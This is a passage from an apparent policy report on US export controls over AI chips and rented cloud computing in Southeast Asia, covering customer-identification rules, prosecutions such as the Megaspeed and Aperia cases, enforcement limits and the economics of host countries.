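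By then the Commerce Department had published its own proposal, in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. According to National Law Review, they would have collected information on foreign account holders and their beneficial owners, including names, addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses used for access. As Blank Rome read the draft, providers would apparently have had to presume that every customer was foreign until they had evidence otherwise. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose rental could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks or disinformation, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*.

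The proposal would not have fully closed off China's remote access to controlled chips, although Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* suggested that it could. It covered only American providers and their resellers, so it would not have applied to Indosat, an Indonesian company that owns its servers and rents them to INF Tech, a Shanghai firm. It would have done more about Chinese customers of Oracle, an American provider.

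The proposal never became law. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting duty on his first day back in office in January 2025. His own 2021 order remained in force, but the Commerce Department did not finish the identification rule. In May 2026, Tan still called the cloud a "largely unregulated channel".

BIS meanwhile relied on advice. Its May 2025 guidance specifically mentioned cloud providers outside the United States, whereas earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American ones, according to A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded*. Most of its red flags concerned chip buyers. Two examples in Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* are a buyer that supplies no final delivery address and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips. A customer renting computing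 power needs neither a delivery address nor a building, so a provider has to adapt these signs. The equivalent might be a customer with no engineers. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* had included one red flag specifically for cloud providers, but it concerned models covered by the control on model weights, which BIS has now abolished.

The first binding KYC condition for advanced chips applied to sales to China. Under the January 2026 policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on the H200, the exporter must certify that the Chinese recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe these procedures and list remote users with headquarters in any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Without the certification, BIS applies a presumption of denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for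 Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the condition is designed for the possibility that Chinese cloud companies will rent out the chips.

The H200 condition requires a cloud company in Shenzhen to screen its Chinese customers against American blacklists, and an exporter in California to vouch for the result. Since 2021, however, Beijing has been able to forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign sanctions. The condition is still narrower than the duty on foreign data centres. A Chinese recipient only has to keep out barred parties, such as companies on the Entity List, while a provider in Johor has to find out whether a customer is Chinese. KYC software that screens well for barred parties may be useless for identifying Chinese customers.

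The administration has also written such conditions into individual deals. It has in practice imposed many of the AI Diffusion Rule's KYC requirements country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule made KYC a general expectation for data centres outside the United States. The EAR's ordinary record-keeping rule also requires providers to keep documents on controlled transactions for five years. A provider that stays below the threshold arguably makes no controlled transaction, so this duty may not cover its customer files. It still has good reason to keep them, because they are its only proof that it stayed below the threshold.

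### What banks have that data centres lack

American banks have had to verify their customers' identity since 2003 and the beneficial owners of corporate customers since 2018. The 2024 proposal copied the banks' 25% ownership test, but neither it nor the November rule adopted the wider system that supports the test in banking.

A bank breaks the law by running a poor KYC programme, even if nobody proves that a particular customer laundered money. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years. By contrast, a foreign data centre's liability seems to depend on whether a specific rental needed a licence, so a provider that checks nobody faces little legal risk if it has no large Chinese tenant. The Remote Access Security Act could change this because, as Tan explains, BIS could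 use it to require verification directly and to penalise providers that neglect it.

Bank examiners also visit regularly. BIS has no comparable inspectors in Johor or Batam, and needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a building there. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware exports. Congress has since raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23%, with several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement.

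US banks must report suspicious customers to the Treasury, and the law protects them from being sued for it. They may also share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering. Similar rules for cloud providers would help detect a company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers, since the pattern appears only when the ten customer lists are combined. A Malaysian provider that shared its list with competitors might currently break its confidentiality promises to customers.

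Shared registers of owners are the banks' weakest advantage. Britain has a public one. The United States built one for the authorities, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in America, the great majority of those the register was meant to cover. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the Treasury's financial crime office proposed in November 2026 to revise how often banks collect information on beneficial owners. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank supervisor, welcomed the greater flexibility for banks in a press release of 17 November, describing it in terms of focusing on the greatest threats (FDIC, 2026). BIS had released the remote-access rule, which the Treasury helped to write, one day earlier.

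Even with all this support, banking KYC has a poor record of catching criminals. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize about 0.2% of laundered money. This figure is rough because nobody knows the true total, and it leaves out criminals whom the checks deter. A better test looked directly at ownership. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that sell this service. International standards required these firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that answered, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. Providers in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens. A firm like these might have set up the Singapore applicant's Cayman shareholder.

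Large rentals of AI chips should be easier to monitor than bank payments in two respects. The first is that there are far fewer of them. American banks, casinos, money transfer firms and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, too many for anybody to read closely. If all 1,026,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals belonged to contracts barely above the threshold, there would be about 1,350 such contracts in the world. The real number must be much lower because a few huge clusters account for most of the chips, so an investigator could spend a week on each contract. The second is that a large training run occupies the same building for weeks or months, while a launderer needs an account for only a few minutes, so a cloud provider has time to notice something it missed at the start.

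### A clean name on the contract

The most promising way to evade the checks is to sign through a company that looks honest. When Tencent used chips near Osaka through a third party, the file on that third party could have shown a real company with real owners and no match on any list. Only the question about resale would have led to Tencent, and the third party, which was best able to answer it, had a commission to lose. A provider can therefore learn more by tracing the money than by reading the contract. An intermediary with 30 employees that signs for thousands of chips is probably paying with someone else's money, and someone has to supply the engineers and the data.

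Longer chains make this worse, because each company checks only the next one. The leniency towards deceived exporters then weakens the control, because every company in the chain that accepted a plausible answer can ask for it.

Providers are also paid by the customers they are supposed to vet. A rental just above the threshold brings in about $13 million a year at two dollars per chip-hour, and some providers depend on a single tenant. Indosat bought its servers for INF Tech only after INF Tech had become a customer. A provider in that position has to vet the company that justifies the whole investment. Banks have the same conflict, as TD Bank demonstrated, but a bank can lose one corporate customer with little effect on its income.

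The fear of losing access to Nvidia's chips gives providers a reason to check customers carefully, especially if they plan to grow, but it does not stop a provider that was dishonest from the start. Under the new rule, a company that diverts chips, as US officials suspect Megaspeed of doing, would run its own KYC checks. Chip exporters are supposed to vet the provider, but they also profit from the sale. Normally, the officials who receive a licence application are the first people without a financial interest in the deal to read the file. Tan proposes audits that start automatically when a renter passes a certain amount of computing power. These would bring in an outsider even when nobody applies for a licence, as long as the auditor does not work for the provider.

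### What the checks cost, and who bears it

Providers object first to the expense. Tan expects the burden of vetting to fall mainly on them, raising their costs and reducing their revenue. The objection is weak for big rentals. If lawyers and investigators charged $100,000 to look into the Singapore applicant, that would be 0.3% of the contract. For small customers, the expense depends on how BIS applies its ambiguous threshold. If it adds all of a site's Chinese customers together, a big provider has to find out where even customers who rent a single chip for an afternoon are headquartered. If it counts each customer separately, the provider can ignore those renting fewer than a few hundred chips.

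Official estimates are little help in judging how much work it takes to screen customers. For the H200 policy, BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 additional hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes per application. That can only be the time it takes to complete the form, without screening the customers it describes.

Cursory checks can also harm legitimate customers. Banks often closed the accounts of entire groups of customers they found too troublesome to investigate, a practice known as *de-risking*. A cloud provider could similarly close the accounts of every start-up with a Chinese founder, including companies that the remote-access rule does not cover.

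Most of the checks above don't require a provider to look at what customers run. They cover who owns a company, who pays its bills and who logs in, and a provider already needs much of that information for billing and security. The 2024 proposal also asked for a record of the time and internet address of each access, which would reveal where a customer's staff were and when they worked. Privacy objections are strongest for checks on stated use, because a provider may eventually have to look at the work itself to confirm that a customer runs only a recommender system. Heim and colleagues' approach, which relies on the amount and pattern of computing, would avoid some of this, but training a recommender and training a language model can look similar from outside.

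The commercial objection to these checks is that customers will go elsewhere. Tan describes some analysts who fear that foreign data centres will buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, but China has too few to export for many providers to switch soon. A careful provider in Johor is more likely to lose customers to another provider that has the same Nvidia chips and asks fewer questions. The 2024 proposal would have given foreign companies this advantage over American ones. The November rule formally removes it by covering data centres in every country outside the United States, but a provider that asks every required question can still lose customers to one that does not, unless BIS discovers the violation.

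## Enforcement cases and what they show

Authorities in the United States and Singapore have brought several criminal cases over diverted chips since 2025, and both are still investigating Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. The cases are at very different stages. An investigation shows only that officials suspect wrongdoing, and a charge is an allegation not yet tested in court. BIS can add a company to the Entity List because of a risk, without finding that it did anything wrong.

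### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and its customers include Chinese companies. It was formerly called 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware, and it became Nvidia's largest buyer in the region. Bloomberg and the *New York Times* reported that it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. *Covert Compute*, a study by C4ADS (2026), repeats this figure. C4ADS is a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records.

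The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024. It attributed the inquiry to its "proactive monitoring" for diverted chips in a joint statement with the Justice Department, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

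Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) describes a separate investigation in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*. In February 2025 the police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations about servers the companies had sent through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether someone had then moved the servers to another country, contrary to the declarations.

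On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that a buyer still has the goods it received, at Megaspeed. Singapore had been investigating the company for about four months. The ministry calls the check voluntary and says it was how Singapore first learned that the Americans were also interested in Megaspeed. The police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang), the same day and impounded her passport. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

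The Singapore police could not settle the question from declarations made in Singapore. They needed records from the countries the servers came from and went to, especially from Supermicro, the American server builder. The ministry says that Supermicro cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI brought little help. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

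The *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Renting the chips out was generally lawful at the time, but re-exporting them without a licence was not, so investigators would need to establish which happened to know whether the law was broken. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

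Bloomberg compared the volume of hardware Megaspeed had imported with the capacity of the data centres it declared, and found a gap. Even a rough comparison of this kind can be useful. INF Tech's servers in Indonesia cost about $43,000 per chip. At that price, $4.6 billion would buy about 106,000 chips, which would draw some 175 megawatts before cooling. A company with far less power than that has to explain where the rest of its chips are. Inspectors can check innocent explanations, such as servers waiting in a warehouse for a building to be finished.

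The case became political in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for acting late, and President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. On 16 November, Commerce and Justice published their chronology, although US agencies do not normally comment on open investigations. The chronology serves partly as a reply to Bessent, because it shows that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

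BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November. On the same day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang under pressure from Trump, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The listing covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred.

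Since Nvidia had already stopped its sales, the listing mainly affects Megaspeed's other suppliers and the affiliates through which it might have bought, and it does not recover any chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it cooperated with the American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be more convincing if BIS could compare the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. On 24 November Singapore's prime minister said both countries were still investigating. ABC News reports that the Justice Department has promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", so the central accusation remains a suspicion.

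### Singapore's fraud prosecution

Singapore has gone further in a related case. After an anonymous tip that companies were exporting servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, prosecutors charged three men with fraud on 27 February 2025. In March 2025 they told a court that the case involved transactions worth about $390 million. They charged a fourth person in April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

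The main defendants ran the Aperia Group, a Singaporean cloud company. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 these defendants told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Another defendant allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that a firm called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. Leasing is a convenient cover story because a provider with no AI work of its own can still have a good reason to buy hundreds of servers.

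In July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies. The police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). According to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), the group's chief executive allegedly put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds into a house. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged two companies and a man who had been a director of one and chief operating officer of the other. The companies had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) puts the value at more than US$100 million. If the total is close to that, the servers cost about US$110,000 each on average, less than half the usual price of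 one with eight H100s, so many of them probably held fewer or weaker chips.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the alleged crime is lying to the suppliers. That is why the fifth defendant's charges rest on money laundering law: the police say that he had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. He faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 on each charge, while the fraud charges carry up to 20 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a server reached China. But the same approach would not work against an exporter who told Dell the truth, or against a provider that openly rented chips to a Chinese tenant in breach of the US remote-access rule. (Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, one of several legal changes in the region.)

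### The accusation involving Thailand

In the summer of 2026, a White House official accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using Nvidia chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Moonshot was not charged in the months that followed. Megaspeed's Thai company was added to the Entity List in November, but that does not show it was the party the official meant.

The remote use would probably have been lawful at the time if the Thai owner had bought its chips lawfully, so the only clear offence would have been the alleged illegal acquisition.

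### The American prosecutions

The American cases all concern chips that people allegedly shipped, or tried to ship, to China.

In August 2025 prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California. The two had allegedly sent H100s and other restricted chips to China since October 2022, through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The evidence included a 2023 invoice to a Singaporean customer for about $28 million worth of Supermicro servers. A BIS officer in Singapore could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and found no such company at the address.

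The Justice Department announced a larger case, Operation Gatekeeper, on 8 December 2025, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty, which makes this the firmest of the cases. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in payments came from China. In a connected scheme, according to prosecutors, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

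The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) described a smaller case in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Four people, arrested in November 2025, allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that, despite its name, had never sold real estate, and shipped them through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments, totalling 400 A100s (the generation before the H100), reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The alleged conspirators received more than $3.89 million from China.

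The 400 A100s have an aggregate TPP of about 2 million. Under the remote-access rule, a provider may rent a Chinese company six times as much computing power without a licence, whereas exporting the chips without one can bring 20 years in prison. The difference is partly justified, because a provider can end a rental and nobody can recall chips from China. But it means prosecutors can pursue exports of hardware in quantities that the same customers could rent without a licence.

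By far the largest case became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a co-founder of a server builder, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The server builder is Supermicro. The servers went from the United States through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for China.

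The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors did not say how much of that total reached China, only that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025. Police arrested two of the defendants, and the third, the manager in Taiwan, was still a fugitive when the department announced the charges.

The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines, in a rented warehouse to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff. Supermicro audited the site in August 2025, three months after the busiest weeks of the scheme. The broker and an accomplice later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers from one box to another. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Counting boxes and reading labels would not have exposed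 the dummies. Switching on a sample of the machines and reading the serial numbers stored in them would have been much harder to fake.

### What researchers found in public records

In *Covert Compute*, published on 9 September 2026, C4ADS used Chinese government procurement records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers to look for chips that no prosecutor had traced. The report describes three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

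Chinese universities and research institutes buy some restricted chips directly. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports at least 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Suppliers without the relevant credentials often included them in much larger orders covering many products, which makes a single chip hard to spot. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

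Another method is transshipment, in which traders send goods through an intermediate country. The trade data include 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments averaged $268,000, about the price of one eight-chip server.

The study's only example of the remaining pathway, opaque ownership, is Megaspeed. C4ADS reports that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China, which is much weaker evidence than the contracts and shipments. If Megaspeed was Chinese-owned, exporters would have needed a licence to sell it advanced chips after November 2023, but its ownership would not show that it sent any of them to China. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, so it does not belong in a total of diverted goods.

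C4ADS acknowledges that its procurement records cover about six months and that it counted only chips named explicitly in a document. It rightly considers its totals almost certainly too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, which would be worth about $20 billion at the $30,000 per chip that the universities paid. C4ADS documented purchases and shipments worth $15.1 million, less than a thousandth of that. Its study is useful for showing methods but provides little evidence of scale, because large smugglers have no reason to name the chips in a customs form.

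Procurement records continue to show purchases by blacklisted Chinese universities, however. One with close links to the military bought H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Yang (2026) reported on other such purchases in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Since the United States began to allow licensed H200 sales to China, the contract for such a purchase has not been enough to show whether someone smuggled the chips in or a licensed Chinese buyer passed them on.

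### Moved chips, rented chips and slow detection

All five prosecutions concern chips allegedly moved under false pretences, and none concerns a rental. Only the Megaspeed inquiry and the accusation against Moonshot involve remote access, and the rentals in both were probably lawful. The lack of rental prosecutions follows from the state of the law. BIS has no record of enforcing the new rule, which could not be violated before 19 November 2026.

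| Case | Start of alleged conduct | First public charge | Time between them | First known lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia, Singapore | November 2023 | February 2025 | 15 months | Anonymous tip |
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months | Not public; a failed BIS check was part of the evidence |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months | Not public |
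| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 months | Not public |
| Supermicro servers | 2024 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 months | Not public |

These intervals overstate how long detection took, because investigators usually know about a scheme for months before they charge anyone. In the Florida case they knew early enough to stop half of the shipments. Still, the chips were in use while investigators built their cases. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s could repeat the largest Llama 3.1 training run within a few weeks, but even the fastest of these cases took 14 months to become public. In the Megaspeed case, at least 22 months passed between the opening of the inquiry and the Entity List decision.

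Most of the public leads came from officials or an unnamed informant. Journalists and researchers found the university purchases and the gap in Megaspeed's capacity. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners, but a sale inside the United States is not an export, so that finding does not by itself reveal a violation. No prosecutor has publicly credited a chip maker or server builder with alerting the authorities. Suppliers may have done so privately, but the alleged organisers in the Supermicro case included one of the company's directors, and the defendants in Singapore allegedly deceived their suppliers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records.

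Epoch AI added up indictments and investigative reports and found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That is a little under half of its median estimate of the real total, which gives some idea of how much escapes notice. The count includes chips that are only known to be missing, a looser standard than a prosecutor could use.

Rentals will be easier to find in some ways but harder to prove. A diverted server is missing from its declared location, so an inspector who visits the right warehouse with the right serial numbers can establish that something is wrong. A server that a front company rents for a Chinese developer is where the paperwork says it is, so it would pass the inspections that diverters used dummy servers to get through. The evidence is in contracts, bank transfers, access logs and share registers, often spread across three or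 four countries. Singapore's experience with Supermicro's records suggests that such evidence arrives slowly.

Prosecutors also have to prove more in remote-access cases. Shipping an H100 to China without a licence breaks the rules whoever the customer is, and BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing that the exporter knew it was breaking them. Under the remote-access rule, the licence requirement depends on the provider's knowledge of who is using the chips. A provider with a plausible customer file can therefore argue that it didn't know, a defence that a smuggler with a warehouse full of dummies does not have.

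### Inspectors and penalties

BIS has few people to look for any of this. It posts about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 the Center for a New American Security counted only one for Southeast Asia and Australia together. Including checks by other US staff, the worldwide total has been around 1,500 a year, covering everything under the EAR, from aircraft parts and machine tools to chips. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS was stretched even before it had to police rentals. Congress has since raised the bureau's annual budget by 23%, to about $235 million, which is a twentieth of the value of Megaspeed's imports alone.

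Identifying a data centre's tenants is a harder problem than visiting enough sites. The *New York Times* counted 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Visiting each one once a year would use about 6% of BIS's checks, though a single officer would have to complete a visit every three working days. But a site visit does not identify the tenants. To verify rentals, an officer would need the right to read the provider's customer files and time to trace the owners. The 2025 visit to Megaspeed took place because the company agreed to it.

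The maximum penalties for violating US export law are severe. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar a company from receiving American goods. Its largest civil penalty came in 2023, when the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei without licences. That was more than twice the profit that BIS estimated Seagate had made.

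Seagate, however, does much of its business in the United States and could not ignore the penalty. Suppose the Malaysian-owned provider in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to the disguised Shanghai firm for $35 million, and BIS later proves that the provider knew who the customer was. The maximum civil penalty could be about $70 million, but the provider may have no American assets for BIS to seize, and its directors can avoid arrest by staying away from countries that would extradite them. Several people in the cases above are already out of reach. BIS can more reliably cut off such a provider's future supply of chips and spare parts through the Entity List, without a trial and on the lower standard it applied to Megaspeed.

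## What Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours gain and risk

BIS can stop new chips from reaching a provider in Johor, but only Malaysian officials can enter the provider's building without permission or charge its directors under Malaysian law. How willing they are to do so depends partly on what Malaysia earns from its data centres and what it could lose by angering the US government. Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face the same choice, though the amounts they could gain or lose differ.

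### Why the data centres went to Johor

Singapore was the region's first computing centre. More than two dozen submarine cables land there, and many international banks and technology companies run their Asian business from the city. But Singapore has little land and generates about 95% of its electricity from imported natural gas. By 2020 data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity. The government stopped approving new ones in 2019, resumed in 2022 with a small pilot scheme, and in 2024 promised at least 300 megawatts of new capacity on top of the roughly 1,400 already there.

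Companies that could not build in Singapore looked to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had cheap land and spare electricity and whose data centres can use Singapore's cables. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a site 50 kilometres away adds only a quarter of a millisecond in each direction. Malaysia also offered data centre operators a tax allowance of up to 100% of their qualifying capital spending. Indonesia has a technology park with tax breaks on Batam, an island a short ferry ride from Singapore, and Thailand exempts approved data centres from corporate tax for up to eight years.

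Malaysia has attracted a lot of data centre investment, at least on paper. Investors have put nearly US$100 billion into its data centres since 2021, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The latest government figures, given in Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), show that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved. Its 117 approved data centres could demand up to 23,500 megawatts of electricity, more than the 2024 record peak of about 20,000 megawatts for all of Peninsular Malaysia.

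Most of that demand does not exist yet. Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that only 55 of the 117 were operating in November 2026. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that, to lock in the price, operators may have contracted for far more power than they needed, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients.

There are no public data on how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of the live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a known Chinese owner or tenant. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. The lower figure is close to the *New York Times* count of 29 out of 85 data centres (34%), although the estimate measures capacity and the newspaper counted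 buildings. In Malaysia and Thailand the share is above 45%.

### How much of the money stays

The investment figures overstate what the host countries gain, because most of the money buys servers made elsewhere. When a company brings a $400,000 server into Johor, Malaysia's investment and imports both rise by $400,000, so its national income does not change.

Rental income also goes mostly abroad. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated from company filings that five-year contracts for AI computing bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year per megawatt, spread over five years. None of the contracts is in Southeast Asia, but the servers cost much the same everywhere.

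Electricity is probably the largest payment that stays in the country, though part of it goes to imported coal. A megawatt of computers, with another 30% for cooling, uses about $1.1 million of electricity a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, or between 6% and 12% of the rental income. Wages are much smaller. If a 100-megawatt site employs 150 permanent staff at $30,000 a year each, their pay comes to $45,000 per megawatt, less than half a percent of the income. Construction employs many more people, but only for a year or two.

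Where the profits go depends on who owns the data centres. American cloud companies usually build their own, but Garcia Herrero finds that 84% of Southeast Asian capacity is co-location space, owned by American private equity firms, Chinese-linked operators and regional conglomerates. Only the conglomerates, such as Malaysia's YTL, are likely to keep much of their profit in the region. The tax allowances reduce what governments collect from all the owners.

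Countries may still gain in ways these sums don't include. For example, a government could ask operators to set aside cheap computing power for universities and local companies. But a host state should not count RM123.5 billion of approvals as income, including when it estimates how much it would lose if Chinese tenants left.

### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Singapore is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips by billing address, but most of these chips are shipped elsewhere. In Nvidia's financial year ending in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of revenue, 18% of the total. Nvidia said that less than 2% of its revenue came from products it shipped to Singapore. Large companies often centralise purchasing there and have the servers sent to another country. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said that customers based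 in the United States accounted for more than 99% of the data centre chip revenue billed to Singapore.

US export rules depend on where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters. A billing address doesn't establish either, so large sales billed to Singapore aren't evidence for or against smuggling. A Singapore company can order servers for Malaysia and have them sent on to China, and prosecutors allege something similar in the Aperia fraud case.

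Customs statistics present a similar problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made, so Taiwan counts a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia as an export to Malaysia, and China counts it as an import from Taiwan.

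The mismatch by itself shows only that servers take an indirect route, and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips is the average price implied by the Indonesian and Malaysian figures, $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is far above that of an ordinary one. This gives inspectors a good reason to look at the route, but it does not show that any particular shipment was illegal.

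### What the governments require

Malaysia has gone furthest in making rules specifically for AI chips. In March 2025 then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment containing Nvidia chips. On 14 July 2025 the government began to require a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. It used the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which lets officials control goods that are not on the official list. The permit covers only chips that leave the country, so a data centre in Johor does not need one to keep its chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai.

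A law under discussion could fill that gap. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia was considering giving the government power to monitor data centres, including their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). If the law included a right to see customer records, Malaysian officials could compare several providers' records, which BIS cannot do from Washington, and notice a company that had rented 700 H100s from each.

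Six days later, after BIS released the remote-access rule, Johari told operators to comply with it. He said the new rules would give investors "clear direction", but Malaysia would ask the United States to clarify them, particularly on licences and services to third parties. He said it would then inform all 117 projects. On 24 November the trade ministry said the investment agency would tell operators not to host or serve the seven companies BIS had blacklisted in the Megaspeed case. It also pointed out that one of the three companies BIS had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian.

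The ministry's instruction covers only seven named companies, while the American remote-access rule covers every customer with headquarters in China. Malaysia has told operators to respect US law, but renting chips to ByteDance is still not an offence under Malaysian law.

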